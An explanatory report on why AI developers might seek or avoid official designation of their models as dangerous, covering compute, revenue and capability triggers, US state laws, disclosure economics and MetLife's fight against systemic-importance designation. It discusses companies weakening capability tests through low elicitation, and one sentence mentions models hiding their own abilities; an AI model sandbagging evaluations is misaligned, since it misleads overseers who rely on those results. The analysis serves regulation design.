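# Incentives for AI developers to seek or avoid designation as a dangerous-capability model

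## What designation means and what it brings a developer

Governments and AI developers have begun to label some AI models as dangerous enough to need special treatment. A designation is a label of this kind, whether a government applies it or a developer applies it to its own model. The developer may then have to publish safety tests, limit use of the model to officials and chosen partners for a period, tighten security around the computers that hold it, or undergo a yearly audit. Models are designated for their dangerous capabilities, which are abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could cause severe harm if someone misused the model or lost control of it.

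In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at attacking software. In June of that year President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyber capabilities. Most of the order's scheme is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported a warning from Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, that carrying the label "isn't voluntary at all". Koopman feared that the government would force on other developers roughly the reputation that Anthropic had claimed for itself.

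Both reactions can be sensible. What matters to a developer is the label value, the benefits of designation minus its costs, and that figure can be negative. It matters to everyone else because developers produce much of the evidence on which designation rests. A developer can make a self-referral, telling the authority that its own model meets, or may meet, the test. If the label would hurt, the developer has a reason to sandbag instead, which means making the model look less capable in tests than it is. If the label would help, the temptation is inflation, making the model look more capable than it is. (AI researchers also use "sandbagging" for a model that hides its own abilities. In disputes over designation the party with the motive is usually the company.)

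### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the measured fact that leads to designation. Four kinds are in use: training compute, the company's revenue, a tested capability, and an official's judgment.

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the "systemic risk" class once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of crossing that threshold, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Developers count the operations themselves. Rijo calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake", which seems right about a finished training run, but a developer plans a large run months ahead and can choose to stop at nine-tenths of the threshold. How much that helps depends on which computation counts. California's definition,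 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer gains nothing by splitting training into stages. The definition doesn't mention the computation a finished model uses while working on a user's question, which can also improve the model's performance.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, so designation will eventually confer little distinction. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The American states set their threshold ten times higher, and only a handful of models exceed it now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

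New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act added a revenue trigger. *Section 1420 Definitions* (New York State Legislature, 2026) defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Accountants already measure revenue for reasons unrelated to AI, and investors and tax authorities have their own reasons to check it. A developer can lower the figure only by giving up sales or, if it is very close to the threshold, by delaying a December invoice until January. Putting the laboratory in a small subsidiary does not work, because affiliates' revenue counts.

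Revenue is an imperfect criterion because it lags behind a company's growth and does not measure danger. A start-up that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay outside the heavier duties throughout 2027. A company with little revenue can also train a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in their statute's opening findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary.

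A trigger based on tested capability comes closest to measuring what worries people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it placed the reasoning version in its "High" class for biology. Rijo reports that this followed 5,000 hours of adversarial testing with partners that included the American and British government testing bodies. The developer ordinarily runs such tests, and outsiders take part by agreement. This is also the trigger that developers can influence most easily, in either direction and without lying outright. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to bring out what a model can do, so a team that wants a low result can try less hard.

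Developers have different ways to influence a designation when it depends on an official's judgment. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models qualify with the help of a classified benchmark. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer cannot aim to score just below a threshold, but it can still argue its case, supply its own results, or lobby. Secrecy also pushes companies to approach the government. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers with cyber-capable models to expect that they will have to ask whether their models qualify.

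Legislators rely on compute and revenue, although these are the two triggers that measure danger worst. The criteria for SB 53's yearly review partly explain why. California's Department of Technology, whose first review is due by 1 January 2027, must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability tests do badly on all three criteria because nobody knows the result before training, the tests are laborious, and the developer holds the model.

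### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Developers set most of the capability thresholds now in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered the published safety policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Usually, a company describes a threat, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon, and derives a threshold from it, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. The company tests its models against the threshold during development and before release. If a model crosses the threshold or comes close, the policy requires the company to apply the safeguards set for that level.

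OpenAI's policy has two such levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it might let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while it is still building the model. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and attaches security tiers to them. Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions because they are more flexible, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

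All twelve policies in the survey included some safeguards on deployment, and eleven covered the security of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in testing. Without that commitment, a threshold means little, because almost any model can score below it if testers make little effort to draw out its abilities.

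Under this arrangement, the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets phrases like "meaningful help" and can amend the policy afterwards. This gives it a great deal of discretion over a result it has a stake in. OpenAI did apply its own "High" label to a product it was about to sell, which suggests the thresholds are not empty. But a company may label itself out of conscience or because it expects to gain from the label, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

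### The state laws in December 2026

Three American states have laws that build on these company policies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check. All three laws use compute to define a "frontier developer" and revenue above $500 million to define a large one. A large developer must publish and follow a framework in which it sets its own thresholds for catastrophic capability, so the company, rather than the state, decides which of its models to designate.

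| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
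| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law was harsher in its first version, which defined large developers by compute and carried penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Registration is now open, and on 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. It is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

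Congress could still override state AI laws. A Senate draft would do so and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled by 29 September.

A frontier developer's duties increase sharply at the revenue threshold. Below it, a developer has to publish little more than contact information and its model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Above the threshold, its duties also include the framework, the risk assessments and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits civil penalties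 to large developers.

Those penalties are small for the companies that would pay them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company that never registers in New York faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the assessments it owes. If fines were the only consideration, some firms might choose to pay them rather than comply. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The wording doesn't limit the ban to understatement, so a developer that exaggerated its model's danger to impress customers could, on the face of it, break the same rule as one that hid the danger.

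### What a label costs and what it brings

Delay is the first drawback developers feel. A company bound by a policy like OpenAI's cannot release the model until its safeguards are ready, and the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. Safeguards also cost money to build and turn away some legitimate customers. Securing the weights may mean denying some employees access to them. A government that regards a model as a weapon may object to foreign users, which could outweigh all the other drawbacks for a firm with a large overseas business. Audits take staff time and expose internal documents. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, grants auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted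 ones, though the developer may insist that they read them on its premises.

The cost of liability is harder to estimate. None of the three states lets private parties sue over a violation of its law, but New York's legislators left every existing remedy intact. A company's own written finding that its model could help someone build a weapon would weaken its defense in an ordinary negligence case.

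The benefits of designation are less well documented than the burdens, because statutes list a developer's duties but not the prestige it gains. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, and buyers who want to find software flaws before criminals do will pay more for a model with that reputation. So will some investors. Designation can also open government business, because Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models. A developer that helps choose its early partners can use the restricted period to tie important customers to its product.

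A rich developer may also welcome the burden of compliance because it falls harder on smaller competitors. Much of the cost is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that audits, security and specialist staff cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 4 per cent for one that takes in $500 million.

Protection from liability could be worth more to a developer than any of this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would free frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company might well want its model classified as a frontier model under such a rule.

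### Why one label has different values

A developer that leads the field may want its model designated, even at some expense. A month's delay loses it little business because no rival sells an equivalent, and it has probably built most of the required safeguards and security already. Designation also supports what its sales staff have been telling people about the model's capabilities.

A follower that reaches the leader's capability level half a year later loses customers to the product already on sale during every week that designation delays its release. It also gains little prestige from the label because the leader received it first. The follower would therefore usually prefer that the regulator see its model as less capable. It might also want to persuade investors that it has caught up, and it cannot easily do both if the regulator reads its press releases. If its main difficulty is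 that nobody believes it has caught up, designation could be worth more to it than to the leader.

Most safeguards depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse, refuse customers and withdraw the product. An open-weight developer lets anyone download its model's trained parameters, or weights, and can do none of this after a download. If designation requires the developer to guard the weights, it forbids open-weight release, and the prestige of designation does not make up for that.

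Designation can ruin a developer only through the duties attached to it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, so publishing the weights does not in itself breach it, and an open-weight start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the heavier duties. The same start-up might have very different incentives under a scheme that restricted a dangerous model to trusted partners.

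## When a developer gains by reporting honestly

The leader, the follower and the open-weight start-up value the same label differently, and the authority can't observe those values or, at first, how capable each model is. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know something the rule-maker doesn't. The developer's private knowledge is called its "type". The paper uses a standard theorem called the revelation principle. Under this principle, if any set of rules produces the outcome the regulator wants, so does some set under which each developer reports its type and has no reason to lie. A regulator that can commit to its rules in advance can therefore consider only rules that give developers no reason to lie, because if none of them produces the outcome it wants, no other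 rules will.

### Two conditions

Suppose only the developer knows whether its model is above or below the threshold for designation. Call a developer strong if its model is above the threshold and weak if it is below. Either one can refer its model to the authority or stay silent. A developer that refers its model gets the label, which is worth V = B − C, where B is the label's benefits and C is its costs.

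A strong developer that refers itself receives V. If it hides, it avoids the label, but with probability p someone exposes it and it pays a penalty F. Hiding is therefore worth −pF on average, and the developer comes forward if

V ≥ −pF.

A developer whose model has dangerous capabilities gains by reporting them honestly, even without a penalty for hiding them, if the designation benefits it, but if the designation harms it, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the harm.

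A weak developer that tells the truth gets nothing and loses nothing. If it exaggerates, it gains V but runs a risk q of exposure and a penalty G. It refrains if

V ≤ qG.

A label is informative only when strong developers carry it and weak ones don't. If weak developers exaggerate their models' capabilities, the authority spends time on harmless models and customers stop believing the label, even if strong developers report honestly. If strong developers hide their models' capabilities, the authority misses the models it was looking for.

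If V were the same for every developer, a regulator would need only one of the penalties, against hiding if the label were harmful or against exaggerating if it were profitable. The difficulty arises when V differs between developers that deserve the label, V(strong), and those that don't, V(weak). Honesty needs no penalties if V(strong) is zero or more and V(weak) is zero or less, because then only developers that deserve the label can gain from it. Michael Spence's theory of education, as summarized in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), has this pattern: talented workers buy more schooling than others do, which reveals their talent to employers. Designation can easily have the opposite pattern, because a month's delay costs the most for the company with the most to sell.

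Adding the two conditions together gives a convenient test:

pF + qG ≥ V(weak) − V(strong).

When the weak developer values the label more than the strong one does, the expected penalties must add up to at least the difference for both to report honestly. Raising or lowering the label's value by the same amount for both developers doesn't change that difference.

### An invented example

The figures for the two developers here are invented. Designation keeps a model off the market for 30 days and requires its developer to spend $50 million on safeguards, but it also brings in contracts worth $200 million.

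| | Strong developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost in 30 days | $300 million ($10 million a day) | $30 million ($1 million a day) |
| Safeguards | $50 million | $50 million |
| Contracts gained | $200 million | $200 million |
| Label value V | −$150 million | +$120 million |
| Chance of exposure for lying | 20% | 50% |
| Penalty that makes honesty pay | Above $750 million | Above $240 million |

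Without penalties, the strong developer hides its model's capabilities and the weak one exaggerates its own, so the wrong model gets the label. Customers might eventually notice and stop awarding contracts based on the label, but that would not move the label to the right model. The weak developer wants the label whenever it brings more than $80 million in contracts, and the strong one only when it brings more than $350 million. Any contract value high enough to make the strong developer seek the label would therefore make the weak one seek it too.

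The RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. At a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $200,000, while the strong developer saves $150 million by avoiding the label. Even certain exposure would cost it less than 1 per cent of that saving. The usual ceiling for providers of general-purpose models under EU law is much higher, at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or an expected penalty of $300 million at the same chance of exposure, which is twice what the label costs. This assumes that the authority would impose the maximum, and a company's lawyers would probably assume something lower.

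Fines tied to turnover do much less to deter exaggeration. A weak developer that earns $1 million a day and has no other income turns over $365 million a year. A fine of 3 per cent would be about $11 million, far below the $240 million that G has to exceed. In New York, the same company would earn too little to be subject to the RAISE Act's civil penalties. The companies most tempted to exaggerate are often small, so scaling fines to company size makes more sense when the worry is that big companies will hide things.

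F and G need not be fines, though. A company caught hiding a dangerous model may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of every agency that licenses or buys from it. The authority may also designate the model once it finds out. In that case hiding spares the strong developer the label only 80 per cent of the time, and a penalty of $600 million is enough. Similarly, if exposure wipes out everything the weak developer gained from the label, G can fall to $120 million. (The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell studied a related arrangement, in which offenders who report themselves pay less than those the authorities catch.)

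The chance of exposure matters as much as the penalty and is harder to raise by passing a law. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) finds that audited reporting stays truthful only if the probability of detection rises with the private gain from misreporting. The invented figures show why. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the strong developer comes forward if p is at least 10 per cent. If its model earned $20 million a day instead of $10 million, the label would cost it $450 million and the required p would triple to 30 per cent.

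There are reasons to doubt that they would. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI firms might have considerable room to manipulate what they share with regulators, much as banks game their stress tests, and that an inspector with access to a firm's secrets would still have to work out when to look and what to look for. Concealment is also easier than exaggeration in one respect. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) discusses "partial verification", in which only certain types can make some claims, and a type that can imitate another can make every claim the other can. A strong model can fail any test that a weak model fails, but a weak model ordinarily cannot break into a network that is beyond its abilities while an examiner watches. This is why the example gives exaggeration the higher chance of exposure.

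A large G may also deter a developer from reporting when it honestly doesn't know which side of the line its model is on, because a mistaken referral could cost it $240 million. The good-faith exemption in the state laws reduces this problem, but it also gives an obvious defense to a developer that exaggerates.

### Silence as bad news

A regulator might hope to manage without large penalties, because a company that refuses to talk about its product looks as if it has something to hide. Economists call the strong form of this idea unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". A seller with seven could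 have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the box must contain exactly six. A box without a label must be empty, since a seller with any apples would have mentioned them. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller can do no better than state the true number.

Milgrom proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show to a decision-maker. He had in mind salesmen dealing with customers and regulated firms dealing with regulators. In equilibrium, the decision-maker is extremely sceptical and the interested party discloses everything that matters.

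Both results need claims that are true and easy to check. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the result depends on fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. In the label-value model, this means that qG must already be large. If unravelling works, it therefore replaces the penalty for hiding but not the penalty for exaggeration.

The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. In Milgrom's main version, the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. His modified version is closer to the situation of an official who has to read a long technical report. The seller has many pieces of evidence, but the buyer can take in only a few. The seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. This assumption keeps the buyer from being misled, but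 he still doesn't see most of the evidence.

In real markets, unravelling often stops partway. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of AI markets where buyers know less than sellers, lists the usual ways sellers avoid full disclosure: they disclose selectively, delay or bury bad results, or make the product too complicated to judge. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthy food tended to use them and makers of unhealthy food often did not. The paper argues that AI companies can be similarly selective about what they report in benchmark results and "model cards", the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits.

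Apple buyers all want more apples, but designation gives a developer two audiences that are looking for different things. If the developer stays silent, sceptical customers, who want a capable model, assume the model is weak, while a sceptical regulator, who is looking for danger, assumes it is strong. They can't both be right, and the developer may have stayed silent because of the other audience.

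A developer whose model lacks a dangerous capability would also struggle to prove this to the regulator. It can show that a model finds software flaws by having it find some, but failed attempts don't prove that the model is unable to, because a better team with better tools might succeed later. Grossman's seller, by contrast, can prove that a box holds six apples by opening it. Because developers have no equivalent proof that a model is weak, a regulator that treated all silence as a sign of dangerous capability would designate many harmless models.

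### Customers and regulators

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study a speaker who makes claims to two audiences that will act on what they hear. The claims are "cheap talk", meaning that the speaker can make them freely and nobody can check them. In one example, a firm wants a high rating from bond analysts and modest wage demands from its union. Neither can trust what the firm says in private, because it would always tell the analysts it was prosperous and the union it was poor. But if the firm has to say the same thing to both, exaggerating its prosperity would invite higher wage demands and understating it would hurt its rating, so it may tell the truth.

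Their test measures, for each audience, what the speaker gains when that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. It measures this gain both when the firm is prosperous and when it is poor. A private claim is credible only if the gain from the audience hearing it is not negative in either case. A public claim is credible only if the sum of the gains from the two audiences is not negative in either case.

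The invented developers fail this test. If the strong developer tells the truth publicly, it gains $200 million from customers but loses $350 million to the regulator's requirements, a net loss of $150 million. If the weak developer does the same, it gives up $200 million in contracts and saves $80 million in designation costs, a net loss of $120 million. Neither has a reason to be honest in public, so nobody should believe their announcements. If designation instead cost the strong developer $150 million and the weak one $250 million, each would gain $50 million from honesty. Their public statements would then be credible, although neither developer would be believable in a private meeting with customers or with the regulator. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

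Adding a second audience can also prevent honest communication. An audience that would have heard the truth in private may hear nothing useful when another is listening, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in the laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. Their subjects passed on more information in games where honest communication was theoretically possible than in games where it wasn't, and adding another audience changed what senders communicated. This gives some reason to think people respond to these pressures, though laboratory subjects have much less at stake than a company preparing a launch.

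How far the result applies to designation depends on the kind of statement the developer makes. An executive's remark that a model is "too powerful to release" is close to cheap talk, but a formal referral may not be. Farrell and Gibbons set aside a case from tax accounting because it was not cheap talk. In the inflationary 1970s, many American firms kept an accounting method that raised both their reported profits and their taxes, perhaps to impress the stock market. Although this looks like a message to two audiences, the tax bill depended directly on the figure the firm reported, whatever the tax authority believed. If filing a referral automatically starts a 30-day delay, the referral is more like that tax return than like a press interview, and the two conditions on V apply regardless of who believes whom.

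Safety warnings can also inform rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its AI system is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. Outside defenders use the warning to patch the weakness. A competitor treats it as a clue to the laboratory's progress, since dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and may then speed up its own research. Ding points to OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

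An advanced laboratory has more to lose than one with a small lead when competitors try to catch up. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often, as the hypothetical strong developer does, but for a different reason. The competitor knows this, so it infers less progress from a warning, though it does not doubt the danger.

Ding's most surprising result is that a larger reward for reporting can make a faster race more likely without changing the share of advanced laboratories among those that warn. Some invented figures put through his formulas illustrate this. Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the competitor speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least as likely as not to be advanced. If it does speed up, this costs an advanced laboratory $3 million and an ordinary one $1 million. The cost of preparing a warning falls anywhere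 between zero and $10 million. When the benefit from reporting is $1.75 million, advanced laboratories warn 10 per cent of the time and ordinary ones 15 per cent, and the competitor speeds up after a quarter of the warnings. When the benefit is doubled, both kinds of laboratory warn twice as often, and the competitor speeds up after half of the warnings. The chance that a dangerous finding leads to a faster race rises from 3 per cent to 12 per cent. Exactly half of the laboratories that warn are advanced in both cases, so someone who studied only the published warnings would miss the change.

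Ding shows that voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk, even after counting the faster race, if a laboratory warns only to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, because it would stay silent if warning raised that risk. An outside reward weakens that guarantee by giving the laboratory another reason to warn. The analysis also assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage the competitor, and advanced laboratories would be keener to publish than less advanced ones.

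Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce the chance that a public warning sets off a chase. In Farrell and Gibbons, speakers are sometimes honest only because they have to speak in public, but Ding's laboratory can prove what it says, so it doesn't need a second audience to keep it honest. A regulator loses little by receiving a referral in private if it can check it, but if it has to rely on the developer's word, it would do better to compare the referral with what the developer tells its customers.

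### Pulled in both directions

In most economic models of private information, people want to misreport in only one direction. A contractor overstates costs, and an applicant for insurance understates risks. Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, studied agents who want to overstate in some circumstances and understate in others. For example, a regulated firm might want to overstate its running costs to justify a higher price, but also to understate them to claim repayment for expensive equipment that supposedly reduced them. Farrell and Gibbons cite this line of work for the finding that opposing incentives can reduce the problems that private information causes.

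The invented example has opposing incentives of this kind. If the contracts are still worth $200 million and the safeguards still cost $50 million, but daily earnings vary between developers, the label is worth $150 million minus 30 days' earnings. The weak developer, earning $1 million a day, gains $120 million from the label, while the strong developer, earning $10 million a day, loses $150 million. A developer earning $5 million a day neither gains nor loses, so it has no reason to lie in either direction. Near that point, small penalties are enough to keep developers honest. For every developer earning between $4 million and $6 million a day, the gain or loss is at most $30 million, so expected penalties of $30 million are sufficient.

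Referrals fail to separate dangerous models from harmless ones because companies with dangerous models tend to earn more than companies with harmless ones. Varying earnings separately from capability shows this. A company that earns little but has built a dangerous model will willingly refer it, because the label is worth up to $150 million to the company, though an open-weight developer may be an exception. A high-earning company with a harmless model has no incentive to exaggerate its capabilities. The link between earnings and danger is a feature of the market and need not always hold.

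The helpful effect depends on the same private fact strengthening one temptation while weakening the other, and on the regulator committing to terms that use this. Where the temptations don't cancel, some parties do more than is efficient and others do less. A designation scheme with badly chosen terms would similarly include harmless models and miss dangerous ones, as it does in the example when there are no penalties.

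### Choosing not to know

So far the developer has known which side of the line its model is on. It may prefer not to find out.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines a seller who can test a product for free. If the law lets the seller keep quiet, buyers can't tell an untested product from one that did badly. They assume the worst about a silent seller, which pushes the seller to test and reveal the result. If the law instead requires sellers to disclose any result they have, and sellers obey, silence means that the seller didn't test. Buyers no longer take it as a sign of a bad result, so the seller can skip the test without being penalized. A duty to disclose can therefore reduce the information available to everyone, even though it was intended to increase it.

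Polinsky and Shavell's (2012) *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* makes the problem more realistic by assuming that tests cost money. Each firm knows how much it would have to spend to learn how harmful its product is, but consumers don't. Some firms haven't tested, so silence is only weak evidence of a bad result, and unravelling is incomplete. Under a voluntary rule, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so a test is worth more to it than under a mandatory rule. More firms therefore test, but they disclose fewer bad results. The paper finds that either rule can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger.

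Suppose the strong developer in the example has not yet tested its model and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is above the line. If the penalty for hiding a result above the line is $1 million, the developer can run the test, hide such a result and expect to lose only $100,000, half of the $200,000 expected penalty. If the penalty is above $750 million, the developer will report a result above the line, which costs it $150 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $75 million, plus the expense of the test, while not testing costs nothing. A penalty large enough to make the developer report honestly therefore also gives it a reason not to test.

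Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found this trade-off in a model where the authorities may catch and fine a firm that withholds findings. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but leads firms to search less for information, and the best monitoring policy does not necessarily eliminate selective reporting. They add that the chance of detection and the size of the fine may be complements, each working better when the other is high. In the simple model of hiding they are substitutes, since only their product matters. A regulator that relied on the simple model could conclude that a very large fine makes up for few inspectors.

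Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argued that less testing is not always a loss. Sellers who may keep quiet spend more on acquiring information than is socially desirable, partly because some of it only tells them early what everyone would have learned later. In his model, requiring sellers to disclose is therefore desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, replied that this result depends on buyer and seller knowing equally little before anyone investigates. Owners often know more from the start, and then mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome. A developer that has watched its model through months of training surely knows more than its buyers. Wasteful testing of the kind Shavell describes is also not much of a concern here, because information about dangerous capabilities is very valuable to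 people who will never buy the model. They can use it to patch software or tighten security before an attack.

AI developers can't remain ignorant of everything about their models. They need to know what a model can do in order to sell it, and they can't train one without knowing roughly how much computation they used. But they can skip a particular test of biological weapons capability, or run it with little elicitation. A developer that runs the test with little elicitation still has a result to publish, and that result may be accurate for the elicitation used.

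Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose could not discourage testing if the government could perfectly regulate testing. Existing rules fall well short of that. American regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A law that required developers to run one named hacking test, with a fixed set of tools and a fixed number of attempts, would leave similar gaps that developers would know about.

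## Systemically important banks and insurers

Companies learn where the gaps in a fixed test are, and finance has the best records of how they use those gaps. During the 2008 financial crisis, trouble at a few large firms froze lending far beyond their own customers. Regulators responded by labelling some firms "systemically important", meaning that the collapse of any one of them could damage the whole economy. Supervisors watch these firms more closely, and the banks among them must fund more of their business with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything.

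In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council votes on whether to designate individual nonbank firms as systemically important. For the largest banks, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body, uses a formula. The insurer MetLife challenged its designation in court and won. Banks have learned to make themselves look smaller at year-end, when the formula measures them.

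### MetLife against the council

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council may place a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. In 2013 it designated two insurers, AIG and Prudential, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, the largest American life insurer. Business Insurance (2016) reported that MetLife was the only one of the three insurers to sue.

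*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), a federal judge's opinion, describes the council's review of MetLife. The council did not tell companies about the first two stages of its reviews, so MetLife learned it was under review only in July 2013, when it reached the third stage. Over the following year, MetLife's representatives met the council's staff 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council then voted 9–1 for designation. Nobody could tell MetLife what designation would cost, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its special rules for designated insurers.

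The council had concluded that firms with money at stake in MetLife could suffer large losses if it got into trouble, and that MetLife might have to sell assets quickly, which would disrupt markets. The council also concluded that MetLife's existing regulators could not prevent either outcome, and that the company was so complicated that winding it up would prolong the uncertainty.

MetLife first argued that the law did not apply to it. The council can designate only companies with at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets tied to financial activities, and MetLife maintained that its foreign insurance business, which held more than 30 per cent of its assets, did not qualify as financial. The council cited a memorandum from 2000 in which MetLife's lawyers had certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business. MetLife was then seeking to register with the Federal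 Reserve as a financial holding company. Collyer rejected MetLife's argument. MetLife had called the same sort of business financial to gain one legal status and non-financial to avoid another, much like the firms with two audiences in Farrell and Gibbons's theory.

MetLife won because the court found flaws in the council's reasoning. The council's 2012 guidance sorted its criteria into six categories. Three, including size, measured how much damage a company's distress would do to others, and the other three, including heavy borrowing, measured how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council used all six to measure damage and declined to assess how likely distress was. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons. The council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed, so they offered no reasons for a change until oral argument.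 Collyer found that their explanation came too late and was also wrong.

The guidance had also defined a threat to stability as an impairment of markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The council added up other firms' exposures to MetLife, including $30.6 billion of one type of security, and concluded that the holders "could sustain losses". It never estimated those losses or identified which institutions they would put in difficulty. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of exposures covered by collateral, arguing that creditors would still spread the trouble by selling the collateral.

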